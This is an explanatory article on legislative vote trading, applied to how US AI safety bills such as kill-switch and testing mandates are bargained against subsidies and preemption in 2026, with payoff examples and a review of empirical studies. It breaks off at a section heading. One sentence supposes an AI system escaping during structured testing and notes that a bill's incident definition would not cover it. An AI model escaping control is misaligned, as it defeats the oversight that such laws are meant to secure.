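# Trading Policy Concessions in Legislative Bargaining: How AI Safety Priorities Are Traded Against Unrelated Bills

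## What legislators trade and how unrelated measures become one law

In a vote trade, which Americans also call logrolling, each legislator supports a measure the other wants more. For example, a member from a farming district votes for a tariff she cares little about, and a member from a factory town votes for her crop subsidy. Both measures pass, though neither had a majority by itself. The word "logrolling" comes from the American frontier, where neighbors helped one another move heavy timber. Congressman Davy Crockett used it on the House floor in 1835 to complain about the practice in legislation.

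Legislators now trade AI policy in this way too. Members of Congress have joined, or tried to join, chip subsidies, export controls, child safety rules and limits on state AI laws to measures that other members wanted. It is harder to win support for safety provisions, which are legal duties, such as testing, disclosure or incident reporting, that lawmakers impose to reduce harm from a technology. Their supporters in Congress have mostly lacked the votes to pass them alone, so they have to consider what they could offer for the missing votes and what unwelcome terms they would have to accept in return.

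### Trades, packages and riders

Legislators can make a trade within one bill or across several. A package is a bill that joins several measures, so members must accept or reject them together. A side promise is a pledge of a later vote or later support in return for a vote now. The package is safer for everyone involved because one signature turns both halves of the trade into law. With a side promise, one legislator has to vote first. No court will enforce the promise, so that legislator has little to rely on except the other's reputation.

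A rider is a provision attached to a bill about another subject. Some riders are one side of a trade, but many are added without one. For example, a senator may ask the managers of a large defense bill to include a short measure on veterans' cemeteries, and if nobody objects, they may add it without getting anything in return. The statute looks the same either way, so a rider's presence is weak evidence of a trade. To identify a trade, one has to know who would have voted differently without the rider.

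In a compromise on a single measure, both sides give ground on the same question. Suppose some members want AI developers to give regulators access to each new model 45 days before release, others want no such requirement, and they settle on 20 days. In a trade, the members who want early access would get the full 45 days and concede something on another subject, perhaps by accepting faster permits for data centers. Real bargains usually mix the two. What each side will accept in either kind depends on its fallback, meaning what it can expect if there is no deal. For opponents of a new rule, the fallback is often current law, which they may be happy to keep.

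### Why a popular bill can still need a vehicle

Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress and enact a few hundred at most. AI bills face the same odds. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens in the two chambers in September 2026, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Each bill goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it forward. Most bills never get a markup. Members can bypass a chair, for example with a House petition that forces a bill to the floor once 218 members sign it, but they seldom succeed.

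A bill that clears committee then needs floor time, which is scarce in the Senate. Ending debate on a bill that someone opposes takes three-fifths of the Senate's members, or 60 votes when there are no vacancies. The majority leader files a motion, waits a full day, holds the vote, and may then have to allow up to 30 more hours of debate. Opponents can force the leader to do this twice, once to take up the bill and again to pass it. A contested bill can therefore take a week or more, and the leader has to prefer it to anything else the Senate could do in that time. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so even a bill that every Republican supported needed seven votes from the other side to end debate.

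The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass the bill on the spot, and if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. Most bills that get through the Senate pass this way, but a single objection ends the attempt. Within two weeks in September 2026, objections blocked two AI safety bills from passing this way.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, brought up his AI Emergency Button Act on September 16. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company, not the government, would operate. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’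 bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy turned that down, saying another study would mean more delay. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Paul told reporters the next day he thought it was "crazy" to try to regulate "an entire industry" in a single day on the floor.

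On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same route with a much longer bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to issue enforceable technical standards. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

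Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He told the Senate that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He warned against legislating hastily or through a closed process. He also insisted that any federal standard deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws," which is a call for preemption, where a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter.

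Paul objected mainly to haste and breadth, and proposed only a study committee. Cruz said he wanted preemption, which was outside Warner's text. That looks much like a condition for his support, but it is not yet an offer. Cruz did not promise to accept the safety board if he got preemption, which would also leave his complaint about the board's powers unresolved.

A failed consent request produces no vote count, so neither episode shows how many senators would have voted for the bills. The sponsors gave conflicting accounts of their colleagues' views. Warner said he had not talked to a member of either party who thought Congress could stand still. Kennedy, according to WFMD, saw "no appetite" among Republicans to do anything. Both could be right if most senators favored action in general but few Republicans favored any particular bill.

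Cruz's committee was no quicker. He was working on his own bill on catastrophic AI risk with Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On the morning of Warner's request, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Meanwhile, Belmore notes, the Senate passed two other Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency.

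The president acts on a bill last, so its sponsors need either the president's consent or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Congress has overridden fewer than one veto in twenty.

### The defense bill, year-end funding and reconciliation

A vehicle is a bill likely enough to pass that other members want to attach their measures to it. The best vehicles are must-pass bills, which leaders feel bound to enact each year and have already set aside floor time for. A senator who dislikes one rider can no longer stop it simply by objecting, because stopping it means delaying soldiers' pay or closing federal offices. The president must also accept or reject the whole bill, because the Supreme Court in 1998 struck down a law that let presidents cancel single items.

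Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, every year for more than sixty years. The armed services committee in each chamber writes its own version, starting from the chair's draft, which is the easiest place to add a provision. Members add more provisions on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee, which the Speaker effectively controls, chooses which amendments get a vote from submissions that can number more than a thousand. In the Senate, the bill's managers combine agreed amendments into a single manager's amendment. This usually requires unanimous consent, so a single objector regains some power at this stage.

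A conference, a temporary committee of members from both chambers, is formally responsible for merging the two versions of the defense bill. In recent years, the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees have more often negotiated the final text in private. They send provisions outside their field to the committees that cover the subject, and by custom a chair who refuses to clear a provision can usually keep it out. An AI safety rider that gives powers to the Commerce Department would therefore probably need Cruz's clearance. Attaching a measure to the defense bill avoids the shortage of floor time and the objector on the floor, but the committee chair who originally blocked the measure can often still block it.

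Party leaders settle whatever remains. This stage is the least visible, and trades are easiest here because a few people control all the open items at once. They can drop a provision that both chambers passed or add one that neither did. Sometimes they reduce a contested duty to an order for a report. Both chambers then vote on the final text, normally without being able to amend it.

Year-end funding has a harder deadline because appropriations, the acts that supply money to programs, run out when the fiscal year ends on September 30. Congress is usually late, so it passes a stopgap and then, often in December, one large bill that covers many agencies. If it fails to pass funding, the government shuts down, as it did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. An authorization is a separate law that permits a program to run and spend up to a set sum, but it doesn't supply the money. A legislator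 who trades a vote for an authorization alone may therefore end up with a program that has no funding.

House and Senate rules discourage writing new policy into spending bills, but the House can waive its rule by majority vote, and leaders routinely add unrelated measures to the final deal. A common kind of rider bars an agency from spending any of its money on a given activity. It can stop a regulation without repealing it, but it generally lapses with the funding, so its backers have to get it passed again every year.

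Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that instructs certain committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. Those committees write their pieces, and the budget committees assemble them into one bill. Senate debate is limited to 20 hours, so the bill does not need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The majority party can pass it without any votes from the other party, so the trading takes place among the majority's own members, and two or three holdouts can demand large concessions.

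The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator may challenge a provision as extraneous to the budget. A provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its budget effect is merely incidental to its policy effect. It also fails if it adds to deficits beyond the years the bill covers, or if it changes Social Security. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian hears arguments from both parties and advises the presiding officer, who nearly always follows the advice. If the presiding officer rules against a provision, it is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill proceeds.

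A duty to report AI incidents would, by itself, almost certainly fail this test because it would barely affect the budget. So would a moratorium by itself, which would bar states from making or enforcing certain laws for a set number of years. Drafters who want policy in a reconciliation bill therefore tie it to federal money, for instance by making it a condition of grants to states.

### Single-subject rules in the states

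The US Constitution does not forbid Congress to combine unrelated subjects, such as farm prices and AI kill switches, in one bill. About forty state constitutions restrict the practice. California's provides that a statute "shall embrace but one subject," which its title must express. Drafters wrote these clauses to prevent logrolling and to stop riders from passing unnoticed. Courts can strike down a law that breaks the rule, or only the unrelated part.

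Judges tend to read "subject" broadly, and many states exempt their budget bills, but the single-subject rule still pushes state legislators away from packages and toward separate bills and side promises. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the bills California's governor signed that month, including two on independent AI evaluators and auditors, 13 on children's safety online, seven on data centers and 13 more on AI. Congress might well have combined these into a few large acts. The rule is presumably only part of the reason California did not, since legislators also like having their own name on a bill.

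### What each party brings to the table

Legislators can trade their votes, and leaders also control the agenda, which can be worth more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three AI bills before the Senate in mid-September and no timetable for a vote on any of them. One came from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to schedule a vote. In the House, some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but, as Roll Call reported, did not commit to any legislation.

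The president can win concessions by threatening a veto, and the threat is often enough. In December 2020 Donald Trump vetoed the defense bill, a must-pass measure, partly because Congress had left out an unrelated repeal of Section 230, which shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, and the bill became law without the repeal, but few bills have majorities that large.

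A president can also act without Congress, which changes what happens if no bill passes. Tom's Hardware recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers until the department relented. On September 29 the White House instead signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading AI firms, and Johnson promoted the industry's stated principles the same day. A voluntary accord makes inaction easier to defend for members who would rather not legislate, and they will probably want more in exchange for their votes.

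Firms and advocacy groups have no votes to trade, but they can endorse or fight a bill, supply expertise, and spend money on campaigns. An industry endorsement is valuable because a nervous member can then vote yes without expecting a fight with employers and donors. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes technology executives asking for rules that officials in Washington were in no hurry to write. But AI companies do not all take the same position, so winning over one does not win over the rest. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in an essay for slowing frontier development and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to match his commitments, while Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without pledging the same.

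Safety advocates use the same tools. Several groups, including the AI Policy Network, ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, back the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. In the release from Lieu's office, the AI Policy Network's president, Mark Beall, argued that developers able to shut down their systems will ship faster and win customers. That argument is for members who worry more about competition than about catastrophe. ControlAI also wrote the material for *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a 5 Calls script for people phoning their representatives.

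Expertise matters more than it may seem, because members and their staff often cannot tell a strong clause from an ineffective one. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so an AI system that escaped during a test would apparently not trigger the government's new emergency power.

Advocates can also oppose a bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Such opposition hurts a bill most when its sponsors hoped to present it as a safety measure. But an advocacy group cannot offer a senator a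 vote on the farm bill, so it needs a member of the chamber who cares enough about AI safety to trade votes or favors for it.

Safety advocates fairly consistently ask for testing before release, the technical means to shut a model down, reports of serious incidents, and usually a public body with the power to enforce these measures. Many also want to keep state laws in force at least until a federal law does as much. Much of the industry wants one national standard to replace state laws or, failing that, a moratorium on those laws. Companies also want benefits largely unrelated to safety, such as chip subsidies, electricity for data centers and permission to sell abroad. In September 2026, one Senate draft already combined requests from both sides. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would place a duty of care on AI firms, let the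 government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

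## When a trade of votes helps or harms those involved

In a hypothetical legislature, three members, A, B and C, decide by majority. A wants a chip subsidy, and B wants a law requiring AI developers to test their models. The table shows what each result is worth to each member. A failed bill is worth 0 to everyone.

| Result | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chip subsidy passes | +4 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
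| Only the AI testing duty passes | −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Both pass | +3 | +3 | −4 | +2 |

If the members vote on each bill separately and follow their own preferences, both bills fail by two to one. A and B can do better by trading votes. A votes for the duty, which costs A 1, and B votes for the subsidy, which costs B 1. Both bills pass, A and B each come out 3 ahead, and C loses 4, for a combined gain of 2.

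Now suppose C loses 5 on each bill instead of 2. A and B still make the same trade, because neither has a reason to consider C's losses. They gain 6 between them, but C loses 10, so the total is −4. The trade raises the total only if C's combined loss is below 6.

Adding up the numbers assumes that a point means the same to A as to C, which nobody can really measure. The totals also leave out everyone who isn't a legislator. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, assume that members serve the interests in their districts that can affect their chances of reelection. On that assumption, people whom an untested AI system might harm count only if some member expects to win or lose votes over them. So the public could gain from a trade that totals −4 for the legislators, or lose from one that totals +2.

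### The argument from intensity

The best-known argument for vote trading is based on differences in how strongly people feel. A majority vote gives equal weight to someone who passionately opposes a measure and someone who mildly favors it. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, argued that both would be better off if the first could offer the second something in return for his vote. Voters in a referendum can't do this because each is one of a great many, none knows when the next issue will come up, and the secret ballot hides whether anyone kept a bargain. Legislators can trade easily because they are few, vote openly, and meet repeatedly.

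Buchanan and Tullock thought that trading would change a result only when the minority cares more than the majority does. That is true in the first version of the example, where A gains 4 from the subsidy and B and C together lose 3. But in the second version B and C together lose 6, and the subsidy still passes because A needs only one more vote and B will trade its vote for little in return. To stop the deal, C would have to make A or B a better offer, and Buchanan and Tullock expected strongly opposed members to try.

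Buchanan and Tullock also saw that trading votes could lead to waste. They imagined a township of 100 farmers who share the cost of repairing local roads, with four or five farmers depending on each road. If the farmers vote on one road at a time, they never repair any, because nearly everyone votes against paying for someone else's road. If they trade votes, the farmers along each road bargain with enough others to reach 51 votes. Those 51 pay only about half the cost of the repairs they agree on, and the other 49 pay the rest. Because every bargain works this way, the farmers end up with better roads than they would have chosen to pay for, and higher taxes. Buchanan and Tullock still thought there was a reasonably strong ethical case for "a certain amount" of trading, presumably because a township is better off with overbuilt roads than with no usable ones.

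### How everyone can end up worse off

In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) accepted that a trade benefits the people who make it, and thought that occasional trading was probably good for society. They worried about what happens when everybody trades all the time.

The problem appears when the example has six bills, two for each pair among A, B and C. Each pair's bills have the same payoffs as the original two, and whoever is outside a deal loses 5 on each of the two bills in that deal.

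| Deal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trades with B | +3 | +3 | −10 |
| A trades with C | +3 | −10 | +3 |
| B trades with C | −10 | +3 | +3 |
| All three deals | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Each member gains a total of 6 from two trades and loses 10 from the trade between the other two, finishing at −4. Without any trades, each would have finished at 0.

Refusing both deals would leave A worse off, because B and C would still trade with each other and A would end at −10 instead of −4. Each of the three does better by trading, whatever the others do. They could all agree to stop, but each would then be tempted to make a secret deal.

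The result depends on the outsider's loss. If it is 2 per bill, as in the first version of the example, each member gains 6, loses 4 and finishes at +2. At a loss of 3 per bill, members break even, and above that they all end up worse off. Constant trading can therefore help or harm every member, even though the individual deals look equally attractive in both cases.

*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reproduces Riker and Brams's version, which uses different numbers. Without trading, all six bills would pass and each member would have a payoff of 2. In each deal, two members trade votes to defeat two bills they dislike. After the first deal, the two traders have 4 each and the third member has −4. After the third deal, all six bills have been defeated and everyone has 0.

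Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can occur even under a unanimity rule, so that rule may not protect outsiders.

### Whether trading ever settles down

In the original example, once A and B have agreed to pass both bills, C can offer to vote for the testing duty if B drops the subsidy. B would then get 4 instead of 3, C would lose 2 instead of 4, and A would end up at −1. A and C would both rather have neither bill, so A can propose that they vote down both. But if nothing passes, A and B would again gain from making their original deal.

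Political scientists call it a majority cycle when, for every outcome, some majority prefers another. Tullock argued that vote trading would eliminate such cycles. Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* reviewed a series of papers that reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that cycles are more or less universal wherever majorities form by logrolling.

Trading can still end if nobody can back out of a deal. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) treats votes as ballots that members physically hand over. If A gives B a ballot on the testing duty in exchange for B's ballot on the subsidy, A holds two of the three votes on the subsidy, B holds two of the three on the duty, and C can't change either result.

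They explain why trading tends to stop by giving each member a score, which is the sum of the member's votes, each multiplied by how much the member cares about that bill. A starts with one subsidy vote worth 4 and one duty vote worth 1, for a score of 5. After the trade, A has two subsidy votes and a score of 8. A simple swap like this always raises both traders' scores, and scores can't rise forever because the number of votes is limited. Larger groups can make deals that lower a member's score, so the general proof is harder. Casella and Palfrey show that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable outcome. If every profitable trade has some chance of happening next, the members are certain to reach a stable outcome.

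The outcome at which trading stops may not be good. If any group of members can bargain, including all of them together, the final outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would help someone without hurting someone else. Riker and Brams found that if only pairs can bargain, everyone can end up worse off. Pareto optimality is also a weak test. The deal between A and B is Pareto optimal even when C loses 10, because anything that helped C would hurt A or B. Casella and Macé note another stable outcome in the Riker and Brams example, in which the same two members trade with each other twice and finish with 5 each, while the third member finishes with −8. That outcome is also Pareto optimal.

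In their review of the theory, Casella and Macé conclude that trading votes for votes reliably raises welfare only under strong assumptions. One such case is when every member has a favorite bill and gains more from it than any one member loses from all the others' favorites combined. If each of three members gains 4 from one bill and loses 1 on each of the other two, passing all three gives every member a net gain of 2. Patient members who deal with one another repeatedly can reach this result, but foresight alone is not enough. In one model that Casella and Macé describe, there may be no stable outcome when members anticipate the whole chain of later trades.

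Legislators also have to guess how much their colleagues care. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, modeled members who know the general spread of opinion but not the views of the person they are trading with. Using American survey answers on inequality and government regulation, Jones calculated that about 38.5 percent of trades would benefit the group. The share was about 24.5 percent in a group where most members cared little about either issue, zero in one where most cared a great deal, and around 95 percent in an extreme case where supporters barely cared and opponents cared intensely. So trading over AI rules may do more harm as more members come to feel strongly about them.

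A and B could also compensate C. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2025) studies promises that members owe only if the vote goes a certain way, such as "if this passes, I will support a project in your district." It finds that a reform with a positive total will pass, provided that members can enforce the promises and don't withdraw them unilaterally. In the first version of the example, A and B could each give C something worth 1. C would then be down 2 and each of them up 2, so C could no longer offer either of them enough to leave the deal. In the second version, C loses 10 and would offer A more than 3 to abandon the deal, so the bad trade would fail. Legislators can't pay one another in cash, but they can use amendments and local spending instead.

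### Getting the other side to deliver

Most of these results assume that members keep their promises. Suppose A and B promise to vote for each other's measures instead of combining them in one bill, and the subsidy comes up first. B votes for it and it becomes law. A now has 4, but would drop to 3 by voting for the testing duty as promised. B knows beforehand that A will have this reason to break the promise.

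Let p be the chance that B gets the duty. B gives up 1 for certain and receives 4 with probability p, so the deal is worth 4p − 1 to B. B should accept only if 4p − 1 ≥ 0, which means that p must be at least 1/4. B could therefore sensibly trade with someone quite unreliable. But if amendments weaken the duty until it is worth only 1.5 to B, the condition becomes 1.5p − 1 ≥ 0, and p must be at least 2/3. If the duty's value to B falls below 1, B should refuse even a guaranteed deal.

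Weingast and Marshall describe the same problem in a trade between legislators who want dams and bridges and others who want a regulatory agency. Once the dams are built, the first group can find new allies and take away the agency's powers. So p has to cover more than A's vote. If the duty has an 80 percent chance of passing, a 70 percent chance of getting workable rules after that, and a 70 percent chance of then surviving long enough to matter, p is about 39 percent. That is high enough to justify the trade if the duty is worth 4, but far too low if it is worth 1.5.

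The simplest remedy is to put both measures in one bill, so that A can't get the subsidy without the duty. But this gives a lot of power to whoever writes the bill. A and B each gain 3 from the package, so a leader could add a provision that leaves each of them 2 worse off and they would still vote for it. Casella and Macé describe a more extreme case with three bills, each worth 3 to one member and −2 to the other two. A leader splits the bills in half and recombines the halves into three packages. Each package wins by two to one, all three bills become law, and every member ends up with −1. A single bill also protects B only until it becomes law, because a later Congress can repeal the half that B wanted.

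Repeated dealing gives A a reason to be honest. Suppose A could make a deal like this every year, and B would never trade again after a betrayal. A would get 4 once by breaking the promise, or 3 a year by keeping it for as long as the relationship lasts. A does better by keeping the promise if the relationship has at least a one in four chance each year of continuing to the next.

Real promises are harder to enforce. Weingast and Marshall point out that A may claim that voters at home have turned against the duty, and B has no good way to check. The bill may also change between the two votes, and A can say that the promise covered only the original. B might also cheat, by making the duty much tougher once A has agreed to vote for it. They can't write a promise that covers every possible change. Members also leave, and when Weingast and Marshall wrote, Congress was replacing about a tenth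 of its members each term. In 2022 Senator Joe Manchin voted for a large climate and tax law first, and the energy permitting bill that leaders had promised him in return did not pass that year.

Weingast and Marshall's own answer is committee control. In their model, only the committee responsible for a subject can bring a bill on it to the floor. If B's allies run the committee that handles AI, they can block a repeal even if most of the chamber would vote for it, so B no longer has to rely on A's memory or goodwill. Members of the same committee can also trade more safely, since they can put both halves of a deal into a bill they control.

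This part of the theory is dated because it assumes that parties place no constraints on their members, whereas party leaders now control the final text of the biggest bills. A committee's power to block bills also helps whoever prefers current law. Until a testing duty passes, that power helps its opponents, though it would later make the duty harder to repeal. Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee would probably have jurisdiction, so for now committee control looks like more of an obstacle than a safeguard for safety advocates.

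### Why a subsidy and a safety duty make an uneven trade

The subsidy and the duty are both worth 4 to their supporters, but A is likely to benefit much sooner. A company can announce a factory soon after the subsidy becomes law and receive money as it builds, and A can take credit at the opening. The duty produces its benefits over many years, and many of them are prevented accidents, which B can't easily show to voters. By the time B finds out whether the duty works, A may have little of the subsidy's benefit left to lose.

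The subsidy is also harder to undo than the testing duty. Congress can cancel money that an agency hasn't yet committed, but it can't do much about a finished factory. It can repeal a testing duty at any time, although the Senate's 60-vote hurdle gives B some protection. A spending rider that blocks enforcement is a bigger danger than repeal.

Congress can write a subsidy as a sum of money, but a duty to test AI models means little until an agency decides which models it covers, which tests count and what happens after a bad result. That can take years, and companies that dislike the rules can lobby and sue in the meantime. A subsidy needs some rules too, but the companies waiting for the money want the agency to hurry. A duty worth 4 when Congress votes can therefore end up worth 1.5 even if no legislator breaks a promise. B can reduce this risk by putting definitions and deadlines in the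 law, along with a basic requirement that takes effect if the agency is late. But A may have accepted the duty because its wording was vague.

B's strongest option may be to attach conditions to the money. Suppose the law pays half the subsidy at once and the other half only after the testing rules take effect. If A helps to block the rules, A gets 2. If A lets them go ahead, A gets the full 4 but loses 1 from the duty, ending with 3, so A has a reason to want the rules finished. Any delayed payment worth more than 1 to A would have this effect. A later Congress could still remove the condition, but A's side would have to pass a new law to do it, whereas under a side promise A could win by doing nothing.

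Lawmakers could go further and make testing a condition of receiving any money. But that would bind only the companies that accept the money, and a company can decline if testing would cost more than the subsidy is worth. This trade is also mismatched, because chip subsidies go mainly to chipmakers, while the testing duty is meant for companies that develop AI models.

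## What studies of real and laboratory vote trading have found

In 1908 the political scientist Arthur Bentley called logrolling "the most characteristic legislative process." Most students of Congress would still agree, but researchers have struggled to show how common it is. Legislators make deals in conversation and have good reason to keep quiet about them, since few voters like to hear that their representative gave a vote away. Casella and Palfrey, who quote Bentley, add that committees hide many trades by writing them into a bill before it reaches the floor. Jones considers data on real trades nearly impossible to gather.

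Even a complete voting record can't establish whether members traded votes. A member who votes for an AI testing duty as a favor to a colleague is recorded as a "yea", just like a member who believes in testing. Two members who vote together on a subsidy and a testing duty may have made a deal, or they may agree on both. Researchers therefore have to estimate how each member would have voted without a deal, and then ask whether the differences from the actual votes look like favors.

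### Unexpected support for farm subsidies

In *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, Stratmann (1992) looked for vote trading in House votes on farm subsidies. Suppose a member's district and ideology suggest that he will oppose price supports for both sugar and peanuts, but he votes for both. One such member is weak evidence of a trade, but if many members give both crops unexpected support, the representatives of sugar and peanut growers may have agreed to help each other. Stratmann found signs of trading coalitions on some votes but not on others.

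A member who just likes farm subsidies would also support both crops, even without a deal. Stratmann tried to control for ideology that his other variables had missed, but it is hard to be sure that the remaining link between the votes comes from trading.

In *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress*, Stratmann (1995) studied a broader set of votes on which observers had already reported deals among farm, urban and labor interests. He found that agreements were widespread, that many Democrats had changed their votes because of them, and that the Democratic Party had helped its members trade. Studying votes with a reputation for logrolling is a sensible way to learn how it works, but it can't show how common logrolling is on other votes.

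### Legislators who went to the same school

Cohen and Malloy (2014), in *Friends in High Places*, tested whether senators tended to vote with colleagues who had attended the same university, a tie formed long before they entered the Senate. They used about 650,000 votes that 209 senators cast from 1989 to 2008, and controlled for how each senator's party and the other senator from the same state voted.

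Senators who went to the same university might vote alike because they have similar views, so Cohen and Malloy looked at when the school tie mattered. They used keywords to match bills to industries, and called a bill irrelevant to a senator if no publicly traded company in those industries was based in the senator's state. School ties had more influence on irrelevant bills and on close votes. Only schoolmates whose own states had a stake in the bill had a measurable influence, which is hard to explain if the senators merely thought alike.

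In the sharpest test, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in support among the schoolmates with a stake made a senator about 5 percentage points more likely to vote yes, nearly 60 percent of the estimated effect of the vote of the state's other senator.

They illustrate the pattern with a 2001 energy spending bill. Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, supported it, and so did Zell Miller, a Georgia Democrat whose state had little energy industry. Both had attended the University of Georgia. But Miller sided with Republicans so often that his vote is poor evidence of a favor. The case for trading therefore rests on the statistics.

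The weakest part of the study is its definition of an irrelevant bill. A bill on AI testing would count as irrelevant to any senator whose state has no listed company in the industry, no matter how much that senator feared the technology. Cohen and Malloy also measured whether senators followed their schoolmates, which is evidence of a trade only if the schoolmates returned the favor. They mention tests suggesting that senators who didn't follow their schoolmates couldn't influence them in return, but they call their overall case circumstantial.

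Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023), in *Logrolling in Congress*, used a similar approach to study vote trading in the House from 2005 to 2015, with about 2.5 million observations. They counted two members as connected if they had graduated from the same institution within four years of each other. Because the House often votes several times on one bill, they could compare how a member voted on that bill when most of his school connections voted yes with how he voted when most did not. This makes it less likely that a shared interest in the bill explains any link between his votes and theirs.

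Battaglini and colleagues found that school connections had about 55 times as large an effect when a vote mattered neither to the party leadership nor to the member's own agenda as when it mattered to both. The effect in the high-stakes case was almost zero, so even a small effect would be many times larger. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that a member was 55 times as likely to help a friend. The researchers also scaled each effect by how much the variable varies in the data. Votes on a member's main issue make up only about 1 percent of the data, so the scaled effect for those votes is small even if friends have a real influence on them. Even in the low-stakes case, the effect of school connections was only about a sixth as large as that of the party leadership.

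They also report that members returned support more than 90 percent of the time. But they counted it as support whenever a member voted the same way as a connected colleague on an issue that was the colleague's main issue but not the member's. By that measure, two Democrats from the same law school would often count as supporting each other even if they had never discussed a vote.

Both studies found that members are most willing to lend votes on matters that they and their parties care little about, though the direction of this result is more believable than its size. The sponsor of an AI safety bill would therefore probably do best to approach members with no AI industry in their constituencies, before party leaders take a position. If leaders make AI regulation a party matter, fewer votes will be available to trade.

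### Forty years of returned favors

Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, searched more than nine million votes in both chambers over 40 years. They used lopsided votes to estimate each member's position on a left-right scale, on the theory that nobody needs to trade when the result is certain. They then looked for members who voted yes when their position predicted no, in votes decided by a margin of five or fewer. They treated each of these votes as a possible favor to the bill's sponsor or a cosponsor, and checked whether that colleague had ever returned it.

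Some favors will appear to be returned by accident, so they compared the real record with simulations in which members deviated at random. Their index is

ℓ = (t − t₀) / (1 − t₀)

where t is the estimated share of apparent favors that were part of a trade, and t₀ is the average share in the simulations. If t were 10 percent and chance alone would produce 8 percent, the index would be 0.02 / 0.92, or about 0.022. Zero means no more trading than chance would produce, and 1 means that every apparent favor was traded.

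| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Average index | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Votes apparently traded | 810 | 4,114 |
| Share of all votes | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| Share of bills affected | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Share of members who traded | 37% | 31% |
| Share of trades across party lines | 63% | 42% |

Trading had declined in the most recent Congresses they studied, when the parties were far apart.

These numbers are small partly because the method misses packages and deals that members settle before a vote, as Guerrero and Matter acknowledge, and because they didn't look for trades of "no" votes. But the true numbers could still be lower. Many bills have dozens of cosponsors, so almost any surprising yes vote helps somebody, and a member may have had a local reason for it that a left-right scale can't capture. Guerrero and Matter say they can't confirm that any particular pair of votes was a trade.

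The motive for trading votes is clearer in research by Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, which Lazrak and Zhang describe, on the British railway boom of the 1840s. Railway companies needed an act of Parliament before they could build, but the rules barred members of Parliament from voting on projects in which they had a personal interest. Those members needed colleagues to vote for their projects, and the evidence suggests that they traded votes to get that help.

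It would be hard to explain all of these patterns without vote trading, but nobody has a usable estimate of how common it is. Battaglini and colleagues classify 42 percent of House members with school connections as active traders in an average Congress. Guerrero and Matter find that about one vote in 2,000 is traded. The estimates differ mainly because the studies define a trade differently. None of the studies of Congress covers votes after 2015, so they can't show how freely members trade now.

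### Bills inside other bills, and votes won with local projects

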